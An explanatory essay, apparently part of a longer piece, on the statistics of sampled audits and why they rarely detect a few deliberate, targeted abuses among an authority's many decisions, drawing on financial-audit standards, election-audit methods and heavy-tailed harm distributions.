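# Can sampled audits detect rare, severe or deliberately targeted abuses?

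## What a sampled audit is asked to find

In a sampled audit, an auditor reviews some of an authority's decisions, chosen by a stated rule, and draws conclusions about all of them. An authority such as a tax office, a benefits agency or a licensing body decides far more cases in a year than anyone could check one by one, so the auditor checks a few thousand and publishes the share that were wrong as an error rate. That rate describes how the authority treats people in general. It is a separate question whether the same few thousand files would expose an official who had used the authority's power a handful of times against people he had picked out beforehand.

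Before the twentieth century, many audits covered every transaction of the period, and auditors abandoned this practice only when American companies grew too large for it, according to *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. The sampling that replaced it was loosely defined for a long time. An audit programme printed in 1917 had auditors pick "a few book items" of inventory. In 1955 the profession published the sample sizes that several accountants thought necessary for the same case, and the sizes showed no clear pattern. In 1962 a committee concluded that the profession's standards permitted statistical sampling, in which auditors use the laws of probability both to select the sample and to decide what they can infer from it.

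PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of companies listed in the United States, justifies sampling by weighing the cost and time of examining all the data against the consequences of a wrong conclusion from examining only part of it. Where that comparison does not favour accepting some uncertainty, the only alternative is to examine all the data. A working group of US inspectors general similarly says in QAWG's *Good Practices for Quality Assurance Reviewers* (2021) that a census, meaning a review of the whole population, may be appropriate when the auditor can tolerate no sampling uncertainty. The case for sampling therefore depends on how much harm a missed case would do. Missing an invoice error does little harm, but missing an act of persecution recorded in the same files may do a great deal.

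Most of this guidance comes from financial auditing, where the items are payments and invoices. The logic of selection carries over to decisions about people, but the practice of combining tests may not. AICPA notes that financial auditors generally base their conclusions on many related tests, whereas an authority that answers for its conduct with one published error rate is relying on a single test.

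### The terms

The population is the whole set of decisions the auditor wants to know about, such as everything the authority decided last year. The auditor always draws the sample from a sampling frame, a list of records that stands in for the population, so a decision missing from the list cannot be sampled. AICPA gives the example of an auditor who wants to know about all of a year's payment vouchers and picks a sample from a filing cabinet. The auditor's conclusion covers only the vouchers in the cabinet, not any that somebody has removed.

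In a random sample, chance alone determines which records the auditor reviews. GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), a manual that the audit office of the US Congress wrote for its own staff, requires every item to have a known, nonzero probability of selection. Its example of a selection that fails this requirement is an inspector of poison-gas shells who looks at the ones stored closest to the bunker's entrance. In the simplest design, the simple random sample, every item has the same probability of selection. That probability equals the sampling fraction, which is the share of a group's decisions that the auditor reviews. If the auditor reviews 50 of 1,000 decisions, the fraction is 5 percent, so each decision, whether sound, mistaken or malicious, has a 5 percent chance of being reviewed.

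The error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong. The auditor observes it in the sample and estimates it, within a margin, for the population. Detection probability, which statisticians call the audit's power, is the chance that the audit finds at least one abuse when a given number of abuses exist. It can't be calculated without specifying that number.

Reviewer sensitivity is the chance that a reviewer who examines an abuse recognises it as one. The sampling standards give no figure for it, but the PCAOB warns that an auditor may fail to recognise misstatements in the documents examined, and that the procedure would then be ineffective even if it covered every item.

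### Estimation, acceptance and discovery

An auditor may use a random sample to find out how common errors are, whether they exceed some tolerable level, or whether something that should never happen has happened at all. These aims need different designs, and an audit built for one can be nearly useless for another.

The familiar task for a sampled audit is estimating how common a problem is. GAO gives the example of a supply depot that received 12,000 requisitions in a year. Evaluators draw 100 at random and find that the depot could not fill 36 of them because the item was out of stock. Their best estimate for the whole year is therefore 36 percent, or 4,320 requisitions, with a margin of 1,204 either way at the 95 percent confidence level. A sample of 400 would shrink the margin to about 576. Reviewing more requisitions makes the estimate more precise, but the design does not depend on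 catching any particular one.

An auditor testing against a tolerable level only has to accept or reject the population, which is less demanding than making an estimate. GAO calls the industrial version acceptance sampling and applies it to 2,500 questionnaires that clerks have keyed into a computer. The evaluators want at most a 5 percent risk of rejecting a data set in which 1.75 percent of the records are wrong, and at most a 10 percent risk of accepting one in which 5.8 percent are. Using a published table, they decide to check 180 records and accept the whole set if six or fewer contain errors. If the only bad records were ten that someone had falsified on purpose, the set would pass practically every time. It would pass even if one of the ten turned up in the sample, because the rule allows six. GAO has reservations about the method because a factory can tolerate a moderately bad batch,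 whereas a moderately bad result in an audit may point to fraud or collusion.

Auditors of company accounts also set a tolerable rate of departures when they test whether staff follow prescribed controls, such as getting a second signature. The PCAOB suggests that a rate of 5 percent, possibly less, may be reasonable for an auditor who wants a high degree of assurance from the sample, and 10 percent or more for one who can rely on other evidence. It adds that a skipped control does not necessarily mean a wrong entry in the books. But 5 percent of a million decisions is 50,000 departures from procedure, and staying within that limit does not show whether ten of them were deliberate.

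The search for at least one case is called discovery sampling. GAO recommends it where fraud or the avoidance of internal controls is possible, and reprints probability tables for it from a 1966 US Air Force auditors' handbook. The term is still used, and QAWG lists discovery as a kind of attribute sampling, in which each item either has a given characteristic or lacks it.

The auditor decides in advance what rate of fraud or abuse would be intolerable, and how likely the audit should be to find at least one case if the rate is that high. In GAO's example there are 500 records, the intolerable rate is 1 percent, and the desired probability is 95 percent. One percent of 500 is five bad records, for which the table gives a sample size of 225. The evaluators draw the sample and read until they find a bad record or have read the whole sample. If they find one, they can widen the review, perhaps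 to the entire population. As usually applied, the method does not estimate how common the problem is.

Finding an error in the sample proves that at least one record is bad. The manual is wrong to state that it also shows the error rate is at least as great as the intolerable one. If only one of the 500 records were bad, the true rate would be 0.2 percent, yet a sample of 225 would still include that record 45 percent of the time. An auditor checking for an event that should never happen wants to know whether it has happened at all, and finding one case is enough to establish that.

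A standard of "never" is hard to design an audit for, though, because a limit of zero cannot go into the table. The auditor has to choose a positive number of cases that the audit should be able to catch, and the required sample grows steeply as that number falls. By the same table, a 95 percent chance of catching a single bad record among 500 requires reviewing 475 of them, and certainty requires reviewing all 500.

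### Ordinary errors and targeted abuses

An ordinary error is an unintentional wrong decision, caused by something like a clerical mistake or a misread rule. A targeted abuse is a deliberate misuse of power against a person chosen in advance, such as when an official refuses a permit because the applicant once testified against the official's brother.

Errors and abuses differ first in how their numbers relate to caseload. Errors come out of routine work, so an authority that decides twice as many cases will make roughly twice as many errors, other things being equal. Abuses depend on someone's intentions. An official wants to harm only so many people, and that number has no obvious connection with the size of the caseload.

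Intent affects what an auditor can infer from a single case. One misread rule in a sample suggests that there are similar errors elsewhere, unrelated to who the applicants were, whereas one abuse suggests that a particular official is willing to commit others, which is a reason to pull the rest of his files. According to the PCAOB, discovering fraud ordinarily requires a broader consideration of possible implications than discovering an error does. Australia's auditing standard-setter, the AUASB, requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of any deviation they identify. A count of errors alone leaves this information out. For the purposes of its guide, the AICPA even defines "errors" to include irregularities, the profession's word at the time for intentional misstatements.

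Deliberate abuse may also be concealed. An abuser knows which file is the bad one and has every reason to make it look like the others or keep it off the list, whereas a clerk who unknowingly misreads a rule leaves the mistake on file for anyone to see. Auditors have long treated concealment as a problem of who holds which powers. The current federal audit manual (GAO, 2026) includes among its control objectives that no one should hold duties that would allow them to both commit and conceal errors or fraud. Sampling is of little help in checking that safeguard because, according to PCAOB, it generally does not apply to tests of controls that depend mainly on the segregation of duties.

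The last difference is how much harm each case does. AICPA explains that when auditors sample to measure how often deviations occur, each deviation gets equal weight, whatever the amount of money involved. If the same rule is applied to decisions about people, a letter sent to the wrong address and the deliberate destruction of someone's livelihood each count as one error, although a few cases of the second kind may make up much of the total harm.

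### Why abuses need a count

Guidance on discovery sampling starts from an intolerable rate. A rate is the natural measure for ordinary errors, but it is misleading for targeted abuses. Even a strict-sounding ceiling of 0.1 percent allows 1,000 abuses in a million decisions. If an official harms ten people a year in a million decisions, the rate is 0.001 percent. If the caseload doubles, the rate falls to 0.0005 percent, which looks like an improvement even though the official still harms ten people a year.

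The choice between rate and count also affects how large a sample an auditor needs. Estimating a rate takes hardly more reviews for a large population than for a small one. GAO shows that if a first calculation calls for 100 reviews, 100 is still the right number for either 20,000 or 40,000 records. But if each of these populations contains five abuses, a sample of 100 gives each abuse a 0.5 percent chance of selection in the smaller population and only 0.25 percent in the larger, even though it estimates the error rate about as precisely in both.

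A usable specification therefore gives a number of cases in a period, such as "ten a year", and the unit the auditor is counting. AICPA notes that the sampling unit may be a whole document or a single line in it, depending on what the auditor is testing. Here the unit might be a ruling or a person's file. If an official wears one person down through ten rulings, an auditor who samples rulings has ten chances to find the abuse, while an auditor who samples files has one.

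### The running example

A hypothetical authority makes 1,000,000 decisions a year. Of these, 10,000 (1 percent) are ordinary errors. Ten more are targeted abuses, one against each of ten people an official chose in advance. The auditor can review 5,000 decisions, a sampling fraction of 0.5 percent, and draws them as a simple random sample.

The starting assumptions favour the audit, and real audits fall short of each one. The sampling frame lists every decision, nobody at the authority can influence which ones the auditor draws, and reviewer sensitivity is 100 percent, so a reviewer who opens one of the ten files will always recognise the abuse.

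The authority made 10,010 wrong decisions. An auditor who reviewed all one million decisions correctly but published only the error rate would report 1.001 percent, compared with 1 percent for an authority with no abuses. In most reports, rounding would hide the difference. The published rate therefore cannot reveal the ten abuses. The audit can reveal them only if at least one of those ten files is among the 5,000 that the auditor opens.

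## How many abuses a random sample can detect

An auditor who draws 5,000 of the million decisions at random has a 4.9 percent chance of opening at least one of the ten files. This figure is one minus the chance of missing all ten.

The auditor leaves 995,000 of the 1,000,000 decisions unread, so the first of the ten abuses escapes review with probability 995,000/1,000,000, or 0.995. If it escapes, the second abuse is equally likely to be any of the other 999,999 decisions, of which 994,999 are unread. The second therefore escapes with probability 994,999/999,999, very slightly less than 0.995. If each abuse escapes in turn, the fractions keep shrinking, down to 994,991/999,991 for the tenth. The product of all ten fractions, 0.9511, is the probability that every abuse escapes, so the auditor has a 4.89 percent chance of finding at least one.

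For N decisions, K abuses and s reviews, the general formula for the detection probability is

1 − C(N − K, s) / C(N, s)

where C(N, s) stands for the number of different samples of size s that an auditor could draw from N decisions. The top of the fraction counts the samples that contain no abuse, and the bottom counts all of them. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric formula, and it applies whenever the auditor cannot draw the same record twice. Written out directly, the fraction is a product of s terms, which here means 5,000 of them. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, show that the sample and the bad items can swap roles without changing the answer, so a product of K terms is enough. That is why ten multiplications sufficed.

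Since all ten terms are so close to 0.995, little is lost by treating them as equal. With f for the sampling fraction, the detection probability is then approximately

1 − (1 − f)^K

In the running example this is 1 − 0.995^10, which differs from the exact answer only in the seventh decimal place. The approximation never overstates the chance of detection, because the chance of missing every abuse is at most (1 − f)^K, as Aslam and colleagues prove. It becomes exact if the auditor gives each decision an independent 0.5 percent chance of review. *Machine-Assisted Election Auditing*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, describes such a design for ballots. Its drawback is that the number of reviews varies from one audit to the next.

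When f times K is small, the detection probability is close to f times K, which is also the average number of abuses in the sample. Here that average is 0.05. If the official harmed ten people every year, the auditor would wait about 20 years on average for the first find, and by then there would be about 200 victims. The chance of ten consecutive years without a find is 61 percent. If the authority can dismiss a single abuse as an isolated lapse and acts only when the auditor finds two in the same year, the chance that it acts in a given year is 0.11 percent, or about once in 900 years.

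### How many reviews would be enough

To turn the formula round, the auditor picks a detection probability c and solves for the sampling fraction:

f = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/K)

To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of ten abuses, the auditor has to review 25.9 percent of all decisions (1 minus the tenth root of 0.05). That is about 259,000 reviews, or 52 times the budget. A 50 percent chance would take about 67,000 reviews.

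| Abuses in 1,000,000 decisions | Chance that 5,000 reviews find at least one | Fraction needed for a 95% chance | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 95% | 950,000 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 63.2% | 632,000 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 25.9% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 39.4% | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 77.8% | 0.99% | 9,900 |

An auditor with a fixed budget can also calculate how many abuses there would have to be for the audit to be likely to find at least one. With 5,000 reviews, the chance of finding one passes 50 percent at 139 abuses and reaches 95 percent at 598. An audit of this size is therefore a reasonable way to detect an official who persecutes hundreds of people.

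The auditor still has to choose K, because this arithmetic doesn't supply it. Other fields that use the same calculation make that choice explicit. Ausvet's *Sample size for demonstration of freedom (detection of disease)* is an online calculator for people who test animals to show that a herd is free of a disease. Users must enter a "design prevalence", the level of infection that the survey is meant to detect. They must also enter the sensitivity of the test, which is set at 100 percent in the running example for now.

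### The rule of three

Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, looked for a way to do these calculations without a computer. He considered elections in which somebody may have tampered with the results of some precincts, and officials can check a precinct by hand-counting its paper ballots. He started with a shortcut called the rule of three, under which the auditor reviews enough items to expect three bad ones among them if fraud is at the level the audit is meant to catch. The chance of finding at least one is then about 95 percent.

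Suppose the auditor returns each record to the pile before drawing the next. Each draw then hits an abuse with the same probability, r = K/N, and s draws all miss with probability (1 − r)^s. This is the binomial version of the detection formula. The auditor wants the probability of missing to be at most 0.05, and taking natural logarithms shows that s must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r). The numerator is −2.9957, or nearly −3, and the denominator is nearly −r when r is small. So s is about 3/r, or 3N/K, which is the rule of three. For a 99 percent chance of detection, s is about 4.6/r, which Rivest rounds up to 5/r to give a "rule of five". Auditors also use the rule of three in reverse, to bound the rate of abuse after a clean audit.

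Rivest's example is a county with 400 precincts in which the declared winner leads by 1 percent of the vote. He assumes that a cheat wouldn't dare to switch more than 20 percent of the votes in any one precinct. Each switched vote changes the gap between the candidates by two, so a precinct corrupted to that limit shifts the gap by 40 percent of its votes. Producing a false 1 percent lead therefore takes at least ten precincts, one fortieth of the total. By the rule of three, officials would need to recount 3 × 400/10 = 120 precincts to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. The exact answer, from the hypergeometric formula, is 103.

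The rule overshoots because it assumes that officials might draw the same precinct twice. If they really did draw 120 times and return each precinct to the pool, they would see only about 104 different ones, and the other 16 or so draws would be repeats. Rivest's correction is to review just the number of different items that the rule-of-three sample would be expected to contain. This is his improved rule:

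N(1 − exp(−3/K))

For the 400 precincts, the improved rule gives 103.67. Rivest had not proved that the correction always works, but he had checked it for every population up to 5,000. Aslam and colleagues later proved it. With the exact logarithm instead of the rounded 3, the formula never gives too small a sample, and at the 95 percent level it never gives one more than about three reviews too large, whatever the population. For ten abuses in a million decisions, the plain rule of three gives 300,000 reviews. The improved rule gives 259,182, which is about 300 more than necessary, entirely because 2.9957 is rounded up to 3.

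Auditors still use both formulas. *Planning*, a chapter of an online textbook on audit sampling, has an example with 1,000 items, 3 percent of them wrong. The hypergeometric formula requires a sample of 94 and the binomial formula 99, so the choice hardly matters there. It matters more when the auditor reads a large share of the records. In the running example, 259,000 reviews have a 95 percent chance of detection, but the binomial formula gives 92.5 percent. In the textbook's example, an auditor who wants the same assurance but will accept the population even if the sample contains one error needs 147 items instead of 94.

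Only a full review could rule out fraud altogether, so Rivest aims only to detect a large amount of it. That is usually enough in an election, because a handful of altered ballots rarely changes who wins. To change the result, a cheat has to corrupt some minimum number of precincts, which election officials can work out from the reported margin. But an official who wants to ruin one person needs only a single decision, which is the hardest case in the table above.

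Very close elections pose a similar problem. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) estimates that errors on just two ballots in every 10,000 could have changed the Senate result in Tasmania, depending on what the errors were, and calls the sample needed to rule out that error rate "prohibitively large". By the rule of three, an auditor would have to check 15,000 ballots to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one error at that rate. Ten abuses in a million decisions is a rate twenty times lower.

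### Fixed percentages and growing populations

Lawmakers often skip this calculation and require auditors to check a set percentage. California mandated a 1 percent audit of its vote counts, and a 2007 Connecticut law required audits of 10 percent of voting districts in many elections. MIT Election Lab (2023) finds that there is hardly any research on these fixed-percentage audits and that state laws do not seem to be based on rigorously defended criteria.

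Rivest shows that a flat 1 percent sample has no general justification. The rule of three requires 3N/K reviews, and a 1 percent sample provides 0.01N, which is enough only if K is at least 300, whatever the size of N. In the running example, a 1 percent audit would take 10,000 reviews, twice the budget, and would have a 9.6 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten abuses.

McCarthy, Stanislevic and colleagues (2007), in *Percentage-based versus SAFE Vote Tabulation Auditing*, criticise election audits that check a fixed percentage of precincts. They argue that an audit's power depends mainly on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the fraction of the population it covers. If 8 percent of precincts contain miscounts, a sample of 60 precincts has at least a 99 percent chance of including one of them, however many precincts there are. A 10 percent audit in a district of 100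 precincts covers only ten and has less than a 60 percent chance. In California, which has almost 22,000 precincts, a 10 percent audit is wastefully large.

That argument holds when the number of bad items grows in proportion to the population, as it does in an election with a given percentage margin. Aslam and colleagues compare this case to well-mixed sand in which a fixed share of the grains are black. A handful will almost certainly contain a black grain, whether it comes from a cup or a beach. But if the whole beach has only ten black grains, a handful will almost certainly contain none, and the chance of finding one falls as the beach gets bigger.

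The difference appears when the population grows. In the table below, the figures for the three smaller populations are from Rivest's appendix, and those for a million are calculated with the same formula.

| Decisions | Reviews for a 95% chance of a find if 1% are bad | Reviews for a 95% chance of a find if ten are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 258 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2,588 |
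| 1,000,000 | about 300 | about 259,000 |

In the middle column, the required sample levels off at about 300. In the right-hand column, it grows in proportion to the caseload, staying at roughly 26 percent. Rivest's county needs about the same fraction, 103 of 400. A fixed percentage is therefore the right kind of rule for a fixed number of abuses, because it keeps the detection probability constant as the authority grows, but 1 percent is far too low for ten abuses.

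Reviewing a fixed number of cases is the more dangerous rule, because as the caseload grows, the estimate of the error rate stays just as precise while the chance of detecting rare abuses falls. If the caseload doubles to 2,000,000 and the auditor still reviews 5,000, the chance of finding at least one of the ten abuses falls from 4.9 to 2.5 percent.

### Why the error rate does not register the abuses

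Even a review of every decision would show an error rate of 1.001 percent instead of 1.000, a difference too small for a sample to detect.

The usual measure of a sample's precision is the standard error, the typical distance between its estimate and the true rate. For a rate p and s reviews, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/s. With p at 0.01 and s at 5,000, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points. The ten abuses shift the rate by 0.001 percentage points, about 1/140 of the standard error. The auditor expects 50 wrong decisions in the sample if there are no abuses and 50.05 if there are ten, but chance routinely moves the count by seven in either direction.

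A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. To bring the standard error down to the size of the shift, the auditor would have to review 990,000 of the million decisions. Even then, the estimate couldn't reveal the abuses, because nobody knows in advance that the rate of ordinary errors is exactly 1.000 percent. If clerks made 10,100 mistakes one year instead of 10,000, the rate would rise ten times as much as it does from the ten abuses.

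Publishing only the overall rate can also hide an abuse that the auditor has found. If one of the ten does turn up in the sample, which is unlikely, it adds one to a count of about fifty. This raises the estimated rate by 0.02 percentage points, a seventh of the standard error, so readers can't tell from the rate that the audit found something serious. The finding is useful only if the reviewers record the type of each wrong decision and the auditor reports the abuse separately.

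### Single decisions or whole files

So far, each of the ten abuses has affected a different person. Suppose instead that the official targets two people and rules against each five times. The authority deals with 200,000 people a year and makes five decisions about each. The auditor can use the 5,000 reviews to check single decisions drawn from the million, or to check the complete files of 1,000 people.

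The sampling fraction is 0.5 percent under both designs. Sampling single decisions still leaves ten targets, so the detection probability is 4.9 percent, as before. Sampling whole files leaves only two, so the probability is 1 − 0.995^2, or 1.0 percent. On average, the auditor sees the same number of abuses under both designs, 0.05 a year. Sampling decisions nearly always finds them one at a time, about once in 20 years, while sampling files finds five at once, about once in a century. The two designs would do equally well if every victim suffered only one abusive decision, so the loss comes entirely from abuses being concentrated on the same people.

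The same effect is much larger in election audits, because a precinct contains so many ballots. Calandrino and colleagues compared checking single ballots with recounting whole precincts for the 2006 US Senate race in Virginia, which the winner took by 0.39 percent. To be 99 percent confident that no fraud had reversed the result, officials would have to check 2,337 of about 2.4 million ballots if they sampled single ballots, but 1,141,900 on average if they recounted whole precincts. The comparison assumes a cheat who targets the largest precincts and switches up to 10 percent of the votes in each. Stark (2023) estimated that one method of checking single ballots would need a sample of about 70 for a statewide contest in California, provided that the reported results were accurate, against about 26,700 for a method that checks whole batches.

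Only part of these savings carries over to decisions about people. The single-ballot samples are so small because reversing a statewide result takes thousands of altered ballots, roughly 4,600 in the Virginia race, and sampling the smaller unit lets the auditor take advantage of that large number of targets. When there are only ten targets, the chance of detection is poor with either unit, at 1 percent for one and 5 percent for the other.

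Sampling whole files lowers the chance of finding an abuse but makes the reviewer more likely to understand what is in them. Persecution, unlike an error on a ballot, may be visible only across a series of decisions. For example, an official might refuse a shopkeeper's extension, order an inspection, fine her for a late form, reject her appeal and then decline to renew her licence. Each decision may fall within the rules, and the fine alone will look like strict enforcement of a deadline, but a reviewer who reads all five may notice that the official used discretion against her every time.

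How much this is worth depends on how reliably reviewers recognise abuse. Suppose a reviewer always recognises the abuse from a complete file but only sometimes from a single ruling. Sampling whole files is then better only if the chance of recognising the abuse from a single ruling is below about 20 percent. The auditor is unlikely to know the true chance, but one in five does not seem a low estimate for abuses that an official has built out of individually lawful steps.

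Reading five rulings about one person may well take less time than reading five about five strangers, since the reviewer has to learn the background only once, but this saving would have to be extreme to close the gap in detection. To reach 4.9 percent with only two victims, the auditor would need to read 4,950 complete files, so each file would have to take about as long to read as a single ruling. Sampling whole files also has a smaller practical advantage, which is that outsiders can check the audit more easily. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) notes that when auditors pull individual ballots out of large batches, observers may find it harder to confirm that they pulled the right ones, and that printing a serial number on each ballot can help. An authority that wants to sample single rulings likewise needs a unique number on every ruling, so that nobody can substitute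 a harmless one from the same file.

File size complicates the choice further. Some people receive one ruling a year and others receive thirty, and someone whom an official is harassing may well be among the latter. If the auditor draws people with equal probability, a person with thirty rulings is no more likely to be selected than a person with one, whereas drawing rulings makes that person about thirty times as likely to be selected. McCarthy and colleagues found that uneven sizes can also make election audits less likely to catch a miscount. In a district of 500 precincts with a 5-point margin, a 3 percent audit has about an 87 percent chance of catching a decisive miscount in average-sized precincts, but only about a 66 percent chance if the miscount is in the largest ones. An auditor who prefers to draw whole files can compensate by giving thicker files a higher chance of selection.

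As a compromise, the auditor can draw single rulings and have the reviewer pull the rest of the file whenever a ruling seems odd, which keeps most of the ten targets. Suppose an abusive ruling seems odd 60 percent of the time and an innocent one 2 percent of the time, and the full file then settles the matter. The detection probability is 3.0 percent, three times that of sampling whole files, and false alarms add about 100 files to the year's work. The 60 and 2 percent figures are invented, and an auditor would have to measure the real rates before relying on this design.

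## Why the average hides the worst harm

An error rate counts trivial and ruinous decisions alike. An obvious remedy is to weight each wrong decision by the harm it did and publish the average harm per decision instead. Criminologists have done something similar with crime figures. Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud (2016), in *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index*, argue that counting all crimes as equal distorts risk assessments, resource allocation and accountability. According to the University of Cambridge, their index weights each offence by the number of days in prison a previously unconvicted offender would get for it at the lowest starting point.

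Suppose the auditor in the running example assigns 1 unit of harm to each ordinary error and 10,000 to each abuse. The 10,000 errors add up to 10,000 units and the ten abuses to 100,000, or 91 percent of all harm. The true average is 110,000 units over a million decisions, or 0.11 per decision, which is eleven times what it would be without the abuses, even though the abuses barely change the error rate. A full review using these weights would make the abuses impossible to overlook, but the auditor can review only 5,000 decisions.

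### An unbiased estimate that is never close

A sample of 5,000 decisions contains about 50 ordinary errors, each causing one unit of harm. If the sample contains no abuse, the auditor divides 50 by 5,000 and estimates the average harm at 0.01 units per decision. If it contains one abuse that causes 10,000 units of harm, the total is 10,050 and the estimate is 2.01.

| Abuses in the sample | Share of samples | Estimated harm per decision |
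|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | about 0.01 |
| One | 4.8% | about 2.01 |
| Two or more | 0.1% | about 4.01 or higher |

An estimator is unbiased if its average over all the samples the auditor might have drawn equals the true value. This one is unbiased, since the three rows, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.11. But no single audit produces an estimate near 0.11. A sample with no abuse in it would need 550 ordinary errors instead of 50 to reach that figure, which practically never happens. The estimate is 11 times too low in 95 years out of 100 and at least 18 times too high in the rest.

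Weighting therefore doesn't even let the public compare two authorities. A second authority that made 20,000 ordinary errors and committed no abuses would do less than a fifth of the harm of the first. But its estimate would be about 0.02, so the audits would rank it as the worse of the two in 95 percent of years.

Pooling results over many years improves the estimate slowly. After 20 years the auditor has read 100,000 decisions. There is a 37 percent chance that exactly one was an abuse, which gives the correct pooled estimate of 0.11, and the same chance that the auditor has found none and still estimates 0.01.

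### The margin of error

The margin of error that an auditor normally publishes with an estimate doesn't account for abuses the sample missed, because the auditor has to calculate it from the same sample. In a sample with 50 ordinary errors and no abuse, the harm scores vary so little that the calculated standard error is 0.0014, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.007 to 0.013. The true value, 0.11, is about 70 of those standard errors above the estimate. The real standard error, which depends on all million decisions, is 0.45, over 300 times what the auditor calculated.

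If the sample contains an abuse, the interval runs from about −1.9 to 5.9, which includes the true value but also negative harm. So an interval that should contain the true value in 95 percent of samples contains it in about 5 percent. To reduce the real standard error to half the true average, the auditor would need about 248,000 reviews, nearly as many as for a 95 percent chance of detection.

Financial auditors have known a milder form of this problem since the 1950s. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey by a panel of the US National Research Council, cites a study of 55 sets of customer accounts in which the median error rate was 2.4 percent. A sample of 100 such accounts contains two or three errors on average and often none. If it contains none, the estimated standard deviation of the total error is zero, which wrongly implies that the auditor can be certain of the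 total. The survey concludes that the classical confidence interval is unreliable for such data. The accountant Kenneth Stringer developed one of the first workable solutions, a method that selects items in proportion to their recorded value and assumes that no error exceeds that value. That assumption suits a $500 invoice, which cannot be overstated by more than $500, but no recorded value limits the harm that a decision about a person can do.

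Kvanli and Schauer (2023), in *The Bootstrap*, recommend a newer technique called bootstrapping to government auditors. A computer draws 1,000 new samples from the auditor's own sample, returning each item before it draws the next, and uses the spread of their averages instead of the textbook margin of error. In one of the paper's simulations, 2 percent of 5,000 items were wrong and the auditor reviewed 400. The upper end of a 90 percent interval should fall below the true total in 5 percent of samples. The paper reports that it did so in about 17 percent with the traditional method and 11 percent with the bootstrap. Tax auditors care mostly about the lower end, where the bootstrap performed far better, but someone worried about hidden harm needs the upper end. Kvanli and Schauer also say the technique assumes that the sample represents the population, which makes it useless here. If a sample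 of 5,000 decisions contains only harmless or mildly wrong ones, none of the redrawn samples will contain an abuse.

### Heavy tails

Harm in the running example comes in two sizes, but real harm comes in many. Statisticians often describe quantities that range from trivial to enormous with a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a case exceeds size x is

P(X > x) = (L/x)^α

where L is the smallest possible size and α is the tail exponent. Every doubling of x divides the number of cases above it by 2^α. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) illustrates this with wealth. If one person in 250 has more than 2 million, one in 1,000 more than 4 million and one in 4,000 more than 8 million, each doubling divides the number by four, so α is 2. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail, with more of the total in the largest cases.

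We can work out when such a distribution has a finite mean by sorting the cases into bands, each covering harms twice as large as the band before. Each band holds 2^α times fewer cases than the previous one, but each case is twice as bad, so the band's total harm changes by a factor of 2^(1−α). If α is greater than 1, the totals shrink from band to band and have a finite sum. If α is 1 or less, they never shrink, so the mean is infinite. The variance depends on squared harm, which quadruples per case from one band to the next, so it is finite only if α is greater than 2.

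No authority can do infinite harm, so the true mean is finite. But a sample that includes none of the largest cases doesn't show where the tail ends, and its average can behave as if the mean were infinite, jumping whenever a new largest case is added. According to *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, a 2024 review of the mathematics, many standard methods are inappropriate for such data. For example, expected shortfall, which financial regulators use to measure losses in the tail, can be infinite.

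The average of a sample from a heavy-tailed distribution usually falls below the true mean, because rare large cases pull the mean up and most samples miss them. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* reports that 92 percent of observations fall below the mean in the "80/20" distribution, where a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land. Fleming (2021), in *Yep, We're Skewed*, gives the example of hurricane losses in Miami, where the most likely loss in any year is zero. He also simulated insurance claims from a skewed distribution whose standard deviation was ten times its mean. The most likely sample average was 85 percent of the true mean with 500 claims and 96 percent with 10,000. In the running example, the standard deviation is nearly 290 times the mean.

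The usual confidence interval fails because it assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve and that the sample's standard deviation is close to the true one. If α is 2 or less, the distribution has no finite standard deviation. Even when the standard deviation is finite, a sample that misses the large cases underestimates both it and the mean, so the interval tends to be narrowest when the estimate is furthest below the true mean.

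### How much data a heavy tail needs

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* compares heavy-tailed distributions with the Gaussian, or bell curve. The table shows how many observations from a heavy-tailed distribution are needed to make the sample mean as stable as the mean of 30 Gaussian observations, when extreme values occur only at the high end.

| Tail exponent | Observations needed |
|---|---|
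| 2 (Gaussian) | 30 |
| 1.75 | 79 |
| 1.5 | 737 |
| 1.25 | 1.88 million |
| 1.125 | 186 trillion |

For the 80/20 distribution, the book puts the number of observations required at about 10^11. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) puts the distribution's exponent at about 1.14 and the requirement at more than 10^9. The two figures differ, but no auditor could collect close to either number of observations.

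Taleb's figures for milder tails deserve more caution. He calculates that a Pareto distribution with exponent 3 needs 543 observations to give a sample mean as stable as one from 30 Gaussian observations, which looks too high by his own definition. He measures instability by the average distance between the sample mean and the true mean, and scales the two distributions so that single observations are equally dispersed on this measure. That average distance can never exceed the standard error, which for this Pareto distribution falls to the required level at 114 observations, so 114 should be enough. Heavy tails are a serious obstacle to auditors mainly when the exponent is well below 2.

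These numbers describe the long-run average of the process that generates the harm. An auditor could measure the harm the authority did last year exactly by reading all million files. But that total would still be a poor guide to next year, because in a heavy-tailed process the worst case so far may be much less severe than the worst that can happen.

### Extrapolating from the largest harms

Averaging heavy-tailed data loses much of the information in it, because the largest observations contain the most information about the tail. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that extrapolates from these observations. Dutch engineers used it to decide how high to build their dykes, as Cirillo and Taleb (2020) note in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*. Engineers who relied only on the flood record would assign zero probability to any flood worse than the worst on record, even though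 that worst flood had itself broken the previous record.

In the simplest case, the statistician assumes a Pareto distribution with minimum value L, estimates its exponent α from the data and calculates the mean as αL/(α − 1). This is usually more reliable than averaging the observations because the fitted distribution includes large cases that the sample missed. But when α is close to 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the mean. An α of 1.2 gives a mean of 6L, while an α of 1.1 gives 11L.

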